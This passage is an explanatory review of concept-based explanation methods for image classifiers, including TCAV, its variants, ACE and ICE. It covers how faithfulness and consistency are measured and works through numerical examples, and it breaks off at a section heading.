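# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: the main methods and how they compare for faithfulness and consistency

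## What a concept-based explanation is, and what it means for one to be faithful or consistent

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "school bus" or "zebra". It computes these scores through millions of multiplications and additions, none of which is labelled with its purpose. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such scores in terms people can understand. Concept-based explanation is the branch that uses properties a person might name, such as a colour, a texture or a part of an object.

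The more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it mattered to the score. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "school bus" and the heatmap is brightest along the lower front of the vehicle. That area contains a wheel, yellow paint, a bumper and some black lettering, and the heatmap doesn't show which of these the network responded to. Some heatmaps are also less informative about the network than they look. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in ACM Computing Surveys, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which certain heatmaps could stay the same after experimenters replaced the network's parameters with random ones. Better heatmaps would fix this second problem but not the first. As Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability*, even a faithful heatmap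 shows where the network focused but not what it focused on.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. The heatmaps for the two classes did not make clear why. When the researchers broke the two scores down into concepts, they found four that had contributed to both: balls, jerseys, people in shirts, and limbs. Each class also had one concept that contributed only to its own score. Much of what the network detected in the photograph was therefore common to both sports, which no heatmap would have shown.

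### Layers, activations and the definition of a concept

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns the numbers from the stage before into new numbers. The numbers at an intermediate layer, for one particular picture, are its activations. One can think of them as a point in a space with one axis per number, the activation space. The last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit, which the network then converts into a probability. Cutting the network at some layer divides it into two functions:

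f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the picture, h is everything the network does up to the cut, h(x) is the activations, and g is everything after the cut. For the school bus, h turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, and g turns that list into a logit for each class, including school bus. The cut doesn't change the network. Whoever wants to explain the network chooses where to cut. If the cut is just before the final layer, g is usually a simple weighted sum, whereas after an early cut g contains most of the network's computation.

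*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function c that gives every input a score from 0, meaning the property is absent, to 1, meaning it is present. In the bus photograph, "wheel" might score 0.9 and "striped fur" 0.02. In practice, methods that explain a trained network compute the score from the activations h(x), so that c(x) = e(h(x)), where e is called the concept extractor. Many methods first produce several values, such as a map with one value for each region of the picture. The framework therefore splits e into a probe, which produces the map or vector, and an activation function, which condenses it into a score.

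This definition is deliberately minimal. Poeta and colleagues also quote a looser one, in which a concept is "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". The looser definition is closer to ordinary usage, but an experimenter can't compute anything from it. A function can satisfy the minimal definition without matching any English word, so the label people give it may be wrong. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of a direction in activation space that researchers have labelled "striped" but that encodes both "striped" and "red".

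### How the methods differ

Poeta and colleagues sort concept-based methods by two practical questions. The first is whether the user can modify the model. If not, the user needs a post-hoc method, which looks for concepts in the activations of a trained network without changing it. A user who can modify the model may prefer one that is explainable by design, meaning that its own prediction passes through the concepts. The second question is whether the user has images with concept labels. If so, people choose the concepts of interest in advance, such as "wheel" and "yellow". Otherwise, an algorithm searches for recurring patterns, and a person names each one after looking at the images that activate it most.

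| Method | Relation to the model | Source of the concepts | What stands for a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Post-hoc | People, through example images | A direction in activation space |
| ACE, ICE, CRAFT | Post-hoc | Automatic discovery, one class at a time | A cluster centre or a direction in activation space |
| ProtoPNet | By design | Automatic discovery during training | A stored vector, displayed as a patch of a training image |
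| Concept bottleneck models | By design | People, through labels on the training images | One unit of the network |
| Sparse autoencoders | Usually post-hoc | Automatic discovery, all classes together | One entry in a large dictionary of directions |
| FaCT | By design | Automatic discovery, all classes together | A sparse-autoencoder unit inside the classifier |

The first four rows follow the survey, which covers papers up to July 2023. It includes sparse autoencoders only as an emerging trend, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that sparse autoencoders solve a version of the same mathematical problem as ACE, ICE and CRAFT. The categories are also not always clearly separate. Some later bottleneck models take their concepts from a language model instead of human labels, and others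 add the bottleneck to an already trained network.

Almost all the evidence about these methods comes from image classifiers. Of the sixteen post-hoc methods in the survey's table, thirteen work on images. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, but those results may not carry over to images.

A post-hoc method cannot harm the network's accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts. A by-design model does use them, but someone has to build it for that purpose, and the simpler versions lose some accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that by-design models should not be assumed faithful and should face the same tests as other methods. Their reason is that researchers had treated the attention weights of language models as inherently interpretable, and later experiments cast doubt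 on whether those weights reflect how the models reach their answers.

### The two steps of an explanation

The explanation "the network called this a school bus because it has wheels and is yellow" contains two claims, which can be true or false separately. The first, the image-to-concept step, is that wheels and yellow paint are present at particular places in the image. The second, the concept-to-output step, is that their presence raised the school-bus logit by some amount. Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish extracting concepts from estimating their importance, but those are steps in constructing an explanation, whereas the two steps here are claims in the finished explanation.

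In ProtoPNet, the image-to-concept step can fail even when the concept-to-output step is faithful. The model compares regions of a picture with stored image parts and combines the similarity scores in a weighted sum, so the concept-to-output step is the model's own arithmetic. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) therefore count that reasoning as correct by design, except for the image patch that shows the user what a stored part represents. Producing the patch requires translating activations back to pixels, which may be inaccurate. If the patch shows a wheel but the similarity score actually depends on the yellow panel above it, the user will misunderstand what the model detected, even though every weight in the explanation is correct.

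In the opposite failure, the concept scores are exact but the importance of each concept is ambiguous. Suppose that wheel = 1 and yellow = 1, and that g computes the school-bus logit as 10 × max(wheel, yellow), so that either concept is enough. Deleting either concept alone leaves the logit at 10, which suggests that each contributes nothing. Adding either one to a picture with neither raises the logit from 0 to 10, which suggests that each contributes 10. The two contributions therefore add up to 0 under deletion and 20 under addition, although the logit is 10. Kůr and colleagues, who call these procedures occlusion and insertion, prove that they agree whenever g is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. For a more complicated g, a concept's importance can depend on which procedure one uses.

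The concept-to-output step can also fail in a more basic way, because the network may not use the concept information in its activations. Researchers may train a classifier that detects wheels very well from those activations, but Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, that such success may reflect only a correlation.

FaCT is designed to be exact in both steps. The pixel contributions add up to each concept's activation, and the concept contributions add up to the logit. In one school-bus photograph, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the school-bus logit.

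### Faithfulness, completeness and interpretability

Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They were writing about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. For example, "it has wheels and is yellow" is a plausible explanation for classifying an image as a school bus because a person would say the same, but that is not evidence of how the network made its prediction.

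Showing that explanations help people also doesn't establish that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided, but users would still do better with them than without them, because the better-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers.

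Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats the available measures as proxies, each with its own assumptions. A common one is deletion, which Fel and colleagues adapted from heatmaps to concepts. It removes the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the logit drops. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than with a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful". An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always depart from it on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how often and how badly.

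Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) likens faithfulness to "nothing but the truth" in the courtroom oath, and completeness to "the whole truth". An explanation of the bus above that mentioned only its yellow colour, with the right figure of 4.3%, would be correct but very incomplete.

Kůr and colleagues distinguish two versions of completeness. Model completeness is how well the best available function could recover the network's outputs from the concept scores alone. Attribution completeness is how closely the contributions of the individual concepts, plus a constant, add up to the logit. An earlier measure by Yeh and colleagues used the true class labels as its standard instead of the network's outputs. A surrogate (a simple function meant to reproduce the model's output from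 the explanation) could do well on that measure while failing to reproduce the network's mistakes, which are often what one wants explained.

Neither faithfulness nor completeness guarantees that an explanation is interpretable, meaning that a person can understand it. For example, if each activation is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and called a concept, the resulting set is perfectly complete, because g has no other input, but useless to a reader. Kůr and colleagues say that their own mathematical guarantees cover only the recovery of outputs, so the meaning of the concepts must be checked separately.

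### Several meanings of "consistent"

In this literature, "consistency" refers to at least four properties, and authors use it interchangeably with "stability". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use it to mean that a concept activates for similar patterns across images. A wheel concept is consistent in this sense if it activates for the wheels of buses, lorries and bicycles, but not if it activates for wheels in some photographs and shop awnings in others. Below, "consistency" without a qualifier has this meaning.

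Other authors use "consistency" to mean agreement between repeated runs. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a framework for auditing concept-based explanations, measures it by the spread of a concept's importance scores across runs, and *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a benchmark for prototype models, measures it by how far the prototypes differ between runs. Nauta and Seifert observe that a trained part-prototype model should give the same explanation for the same image every time, but that retraining it from another random starting point can change the outcome. Fel and colleagues use "stability" for a very similar property, which they test by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, pairing up the results and checking whether the paired directions coincide. "Stability across reruns" is a clearer name for all of these properties.

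An explanation is stable under perturbation if it changes little when the image is altered in small ways that ought to make no difference. *ConceptSMILE* tests for this by adding superficial artefacts of no clinical significance, and Nauta and Seifert call it continuity. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, in the form that explanations should be similar when the inputs are similar and the model decides similarly. The assumption needs some care with by-design models. If lightly compressing a photograph makes a model's own concept scores change sharply, an explanation that changes with them is accurate, and the instability is a fault in the model.

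Finally, Nicolson and colleagues consider consistency across layers. Let m be the function that maps the activations a₁ at an earlier layer to the activations a₂ at a later one. Two concept directions, v₁ at the earlier layer and v₂ at the later one, are consistent if m(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input. Adding the "wheel" direction at the earlier layer would then have the same effect as adding the "wheel" direction at the later one. If the equation fails, the two directions affect the network differently even though they share a label.

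A concept can be consistent across images without being faithful, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network's school-bus logit is ten times the amount of yellow in the picture and depends on nothing else. The activations also hold information about wheels, which the network needs for other classes. A post-hoc method finds a concept that is consistent because it responds to wheels, and only to wheels, in every photograph. Close-up pictures of buses contain both more yellow and more wheel, so among school-bus pictures the wheel score tracks the logit, and the method reports wheels as the reason for the prediction. The concept might even do well on model completeness if tested on those pictures alone. But if the bus were repainted white, the logit would fall to zero and the wheel score would not change.

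A second network has a unit that responds to yellow paint in some photographs and to palm trees in others, and the network multiplies that unit's score by ten to get its school-bus logit. For one picture, the explanation correctly gives the unit's score as 0.8 and its contribution as 8, and correctly marks the exact pixels responsible. But the pictures that activate the unit most strongly are a mix of buses and beaches, so a person looking through them would find no single property to name.

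## TCAV: testing a concept that a person has named

Someone who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes can test the idea with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for people who have a trained network, don't want to change it, and may know little about machine learning. The user supplies example images of the concept, which needn't be one of the network's classes or training labels. TCAV then gives a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer tested.

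### From example images to a score

The user first collects images that show the concept, such as striped fabrics and walls, and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept from a search engine were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests. The network then computes the activations h(x) for each image x at the chosen layer.

Next, the user trains a linear classifier on the activations to tell the two sets apart. The classifier places a flat boundary in activation space, with as many of the striped images as possible on one side and of the random images on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. If the classifier does well on images it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about stripes.

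The network may still ignore that information, so the next step is to measure how the class logit responds to it. For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and gₖ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, which computes the logit for class k. The gradient ∇gₖ lists how fast the logit rises as each activation increases. Its dot product with v is therefore how fast the logit rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, 0). Then S = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4, and a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the zebra logit by about 0.004.

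The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a sensitivity S above zero. If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.01 and −0.02, the score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. ACE, which finds concepts automatically, uses the same score to rank them.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal because the score depends only on the sign of S. If the user cuts the network just before a final layer that computes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every image. All zebra photographs then have the same sensitivity to stripes, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

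Finally, the user has to rule out chance, because the procedure produces a CAV from any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs, each with a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the average score with that of CAVs trained only on random images. In Kim and colleagues' test on zebras, "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always came out as the most important.

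A CAV can also be trained against images of related concepts instead of random images. To test whether stripes matter more to the zebra class than other textures do, Kim and colleagues trained the "striped" CAV against images of dots and meshes. The resulting direction represents what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes, which is slightly different from stripes in general.

### A test with captions

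Kim and colleagues also created a case in which they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They wrote captions on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and made four versions of the data. In one, the caption always named the right class. In the others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. They trained one network on each version, and each network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on images without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

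The networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for the cab images was also high. Networks trained on less reliable captions recognised cucumbers more accurately without captions, and their TCAV scores for the cucumber images were also higher. TCAV had therefore identified the feature that each network used.

Heatmaps did much worse. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since people had to interpret the heatmaps while the researchers read the TCAV scores directly. The test was also easy for TCAV because the CAV for captions came from images in which everything except the caption was scrambled, so the two concepts hardly overlapped. Concepts such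 as stripes and fur are harder to separate.

### Why the score changes between runs

A different batch of random images produces a slightly different CAV. Suppose a new batch lowers all five zebra sensitivities by 0.02, to 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, −0.01 and −0.04. The fourth photograph's sensitivity is now negative, so the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although the network and the striped images are the same.

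Using more random images only partly solves this, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) show in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They keep the concept images fixed and increase the number of random images, N. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance. The sensitivity of each image becomes more stable at the same rate, but the TCAV score often doesn't.

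In their experiments, they varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the procedure ten times. The image tests used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and on several other networks. They also tested models for text, tables, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every setting. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score either stayed about the same or fell at first and then levelled off.

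Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline images, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. If a photograph's sensitivity would be exactly zero with unlimited random images, then with any finite number it comes out slightly above zero about half the time and slightly below the other half. Using more random images makes these deviations smaller, but the photograph still counts as 1 in some runs and 0 in others. An image whose true sensitivity is 0.01 eventually settles, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of random images, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The changes don't cancel out across photographs either, because every photograph is scored with the same CAV and several borderline ones may change sign together.

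This matters more for some models than for others. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curve that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to the score's variance levels off at about 0.0013, or a standard deviation of about 0.04. Variation that small would rarely change the conclusion drawn from a score of 0.8. For one layer of a text classifier, the curve levels off at about 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15, enough to make a moderately positive score look neutral in some runs.

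Wenkmann and Garreau's advice depends on whether the user needs a stable score or a stable direction. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs, training a CAV in each, and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues had already recommended. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network, they recommend using all the random images to compute one CAV by the difference of means, which is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the random images. This method requires no classifier training, and they cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster. It was also the most stable of the estimators for a given amount of computing time.

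### Replacing the yes/no vote

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, locate the problem in the vote itself. A sensitivity of 0.01 counts as fully positive and one of −0.01 as not positive at all, even when the difference is well within the error of the CAV. They replace this yes/no vote with Φ(α·S), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is zero. The number α sets how steep the rise is, and a very large α gives the original TCAV score again. With α = 10, the zebra example becomes:

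| Photograph | S, first batch | Yes/no vote | Smooth vote | S, second batch | Yes/no vote | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.79 | | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The smooth score falls by only about 0.03, because the fourth photograph's vote moves from 0.54 to 0.46 instead of from 1 to 0.

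The value 10 is only for illustration. Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting α separately for each image, as 1 divided by the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across possible CAVs. Using 10 throughout assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 for every image. With their setting, and if the errors are roughly normal, each vote can be read as the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive.

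They also dispute the advice to divide the images among many runs. Each CAV is then trained on fewer images, which makes it noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. For example, if an image's true sensitivity is positive and equals one standard deviation of the error of a single CAV trained on all the images, that CAV gives a positive sensitivity 84% of the time. If ten CAVs share the images, the error of each is about three times as large, and the share of positive results falls to 62%. The average varies less between repetitions, but it understates the concept's effect. Under their model, one CAV with a suitably chosen α gives the same expected score as the multi-run average, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept, its variance is about a third lower.

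Wenkmann and Garreau use the same concept images in every run and divide only the random ones. Random images are usually plentiful, so a user can often add runs without using fewer images in each. Schnoor and colleagues instead assume a fixed total and divide the concept images as well. Their objection therefore matters most when images are scarce or training many CAVs takes too long.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 newly drawn CAVs per setting. For every method, including ordinary TCAV, the variance of the score fell as the number of images grew, so the levelling-off that Wenkmann and Garreau observed isn't universal. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, but the way the researchers computed the reference direction for an attribute made a considerable difference. They could pool all the birds, or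 compare birds with and without the attribute within each species and then average the results. Pooling risks mixing the attribute with the species that tend to have it, and more runs or a smoother vote can't correct for that.

### Whether the direction matches its label

Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple shapes. The experimenter controls each shape's properties, such as colour, texture and position, and chooses which properties define a class. A network that is accurate on a class such as "striped triangles" should depend on stripes and triangles, and the experimenter can check whether the TCAV scores agree.

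Nicolson and colleagues first compared scores across layers. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, the scores for "striped" indicated a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer but suggested no influence at earlier layers. They speculate that CAVs from different layers represent different components of the same concept.

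To see how common such conflicts are, they scored the agreement between layers from 0, where the layers are evenly split between positive and negative, to 1, where they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, so most combinations of concept and class were fairly consistent. But 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in the photographs scored 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

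A CAV can also mix related concepts. In one version of Elements, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In a second version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The "red" CAV then pointed partly in the same direction as the "triangle" CAV, and "red" also had a high score for the class.

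Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they infer that it probably didn't use colour. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a red shape in this dataset is always a triangle, and a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. The TCAV score can't distinguish a network that does this from one that ignores colour but has a "red" CAV that overlaps with "triangle".

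A concept's position in the example images can also affect its CAV. Many layers of a convolutional network keep a separate set of activations for each region of an image, and the CAV has a separate part for each region too. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a CAV on images with stripes only on the left, the parts for the right side were close to zero. They then tested the class "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from chance. This sensitivity to position is useful for testing whether a network's output depends on where a concept appears. It is a problem if the example images all happen to show the concept in the same place and the user doesn't notice.

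All three effects appeared when they applied TCAV to a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They trained CAVs for medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and for possible distractions, such as a ruler in the photograph. When the comparison images were random, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAV for regular blood vessels then resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other, probably because both had been trained against the same comparison images.

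Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because the directions didn't represent the concepts they were named after. The scores nevertheless looked convincing, since many agreed across layers and the irregular features scored high for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. For the ruler, the classifiers were accurate, but the scores indicated a positive influence on malignancy at one layer and a negative influence at another.

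They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping which regions of the image each CAV depends on.

### The choice of images and concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues had already found evidence that CAVs depend heavily on the example images. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts on the same scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from the Pascal dataset. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was slightly negative.

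The images in the two datasets have different content, which may explain part of the gap. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Activation space also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so many directions can separate the same two sets of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs, not the resulting TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a user would reach a different conclusion. They recommend choosing example images that resemble the network's training data.

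Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises these objects and infers the room from them. If so, the objects should be easier to recognise than the room. But when they trained linear classifiers on a network's activations, the concepts were generally harder to recognise than the classes. On a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each label is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a bird dataset, the figures were 2.3% and 65.9%. Another concept-based method had explained "bathroom" with five concepts, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

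This makes the simple explanation less likely, but the concepts could still matter. A network could combine many weak signs of toilets, tiles and taps into a confident prediction of "bathroom" without detecting any one of them reliably. A TCAV user can spot this problem in advance, because a concept that is hard to learn usually produces a CAV with poor accuracy on new images.

The same researchers also tested how many concepts people can use, in a study with 125 participants. People recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation contained 8 concepts, and 57% when it contained 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the model's output correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw example images instead. TCAV suits short lists better than most methods do because the user chooses which concepts to test, but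 the user may leave out the one that matters most.

### What a TCAV score establishes

A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" means that, for 80% of the zebra images, moving the activations at the chosen layer slightly along the vector learned for "striped" would raise the zebra logit. This result describes the network's own computation because the gradients come from the network rather than a surrogate model.

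The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every zebra image had a sensitivity of 0.001, the score would be 1. The significance test doesn't measure it either, because with 500 runs even a tiny effect can pass. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs would be highly significant, although the concept would have almost no consistent influence.

The score also doesn't show how much a concept contributed to a prediction, because it depends on what would happen if there were slightly more of the concept. In the earlier example, where the school-bus logit is 10 × max(wheel, yellow), suppose a photograph has wheel = 1 and yellow = 0.9. Slightly more yellow wouldn't change the logit, so the sensitivity to yellow is zero and the photograph doesn't add to the score. Yet if the wheels were hidden, yellow alone would produce a logit of 9. If all the bus photographs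 were like this one, the TCAV score for yellow would be 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the logit.

The score doesn't show whether the vector represents stripes. One way Kim and colleagues check what a CAV represents is to sort new images by their similarity to it. When they sorted images of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which suggests that the CAV had picked up suits and ties.

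A TCAV score is more convincing when it agrees with something the user can observe independently. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The concept "aneurysms" had a relatively high score for grade 1, the mild form, although doctors associate aneurysms with a higher grade. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate, and too much weight on aneurysms would explain that error. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce that weight. A direct test of the explanation would be to edit the aneurysms out of the images and see whether the grades improve.

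## ACE, ICE and CRAFT: finding concepts in a trained model's activations

TCAV users can only test concepts they have thought of. ACE, ICE and CRAFT instead search the activations for concepts, which a person names afterwards.

### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which explains one class at a time. To explain "police van", ACE takes 50 photographs of police vans and divides each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour and texture, because large segments can capture objects and small ones textures. It then resizes each segment to fit the network's input, fills the empty space with grey, and records the activations at a late layer.

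Next, ACE groups segments with similar activations using k-means clustering, which places a set number of centres (here 25) in activation space and assigns each segment to the nearest one. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and ACE ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. Users can compute the underlying CAVs by different methods, and *FastCAV* (2025) uses a faster one that it describes as suitable for ACE.

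Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the police van class, the lettering on the vehicle was important, but not the asphalt. For the basketball class, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For instance, it could recognize a zebra from pieces of its skin, without the animal's shape. This direct test of the concepts on the network supports the importance scores.

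ACE discards most of its image segments. Fifty photographs with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, but 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000. Because the segments overlap, the share of image content lost is smaller than the share of segments discarded, but ACE has no way to measure how much of the network's behaviour it has left out. It can also return duplicate concepts. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes them.

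### Factorising the activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) designed ICE so that the user can go back from the concepts to the prediction and see what is missing (*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*). ICE uses the network's activations for each location in an image, usually from the last layer that keeps them separate, rather than cutting up the photographs.

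ICE stacks these activations into a matrix Z, with one row per location in each class image and one column per channel (a channel is one of the numbers that the layer computes at every location). It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to Z:

Z ≈ C × D

D is the dictionary, in which each row is one concept's direction in activation space. C holds the coefficients, with one row per location and one column per concept, so each entry is the amount of that concept at that location. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) chooses C and D to minimise the squared difference between Z and C × D while keeping every entry at zero or above, so concepts can add to each other but cannot cancel out.

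Suppose a layer has three channels, and NMF finds two concepts, wheel = (2, 0, 1) and yellow = (0, 1, 1). A school-bus photograph with three locations might look like this:

| Location | Wheel coefficient | Yellow coefficient | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | 2 | 0 | (4, 0, 2) |
| Wheel arch | 1 | 2 | (2, 2, 3) |
| Side panel | 0 | 4 | (0, 4, 4) |
| Average | 1 | 2 | (2, 2, 3) |

At the wheel arch, for example, 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3).

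After this layer, the network averages the activations over the locations and computes a weighted sum for each class. In this example, the school-bus class has weights (1, 3, −1) and a constant of 1. The weight of a concept is the dot product of its direction with these weights, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for wheel and 3 − 1 = 2 for yellow. Each concept contributes its weight times its average coefficient, so wheel contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and yellow contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Adding the constant gives 6, which matches the network's own calculation, 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × (−1) + 1 = 6.

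Real factorisations are approximate. Suppose the true activations at every location differ from the reconstruction by (0.1, 0.2, −0.2). The best coefficients for this dictionary stay the same, so the contributions still add up to 6, but the network's logit is now 6.9.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the reconstruction error times the largest change in output that a unit change in the activations can cause. Here the averaged activations are off by a distance of 0.3 and the weight vector has length 3.3, so the logit can't be off by more than about 1.0. A large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean a large output error, because the network may not use the part that is missing.

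Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. K-means would have to assign the wheel arch to either wheel or yellow. PCA can use negative amounts, so it might describe a location as "minus two wheels". With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst.

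People had the most trouble with PCA, however. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw an image with one region highlighted and five rows of example images, each row showing a different concept from the same class. They had to choose the row that matched the region, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
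| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than clustering only with Inception-V3. On ImageNet, participants were wrong more often than right with PCA, but they were about as confident as with the other methods.

### Splitting, ranking and locating concepts

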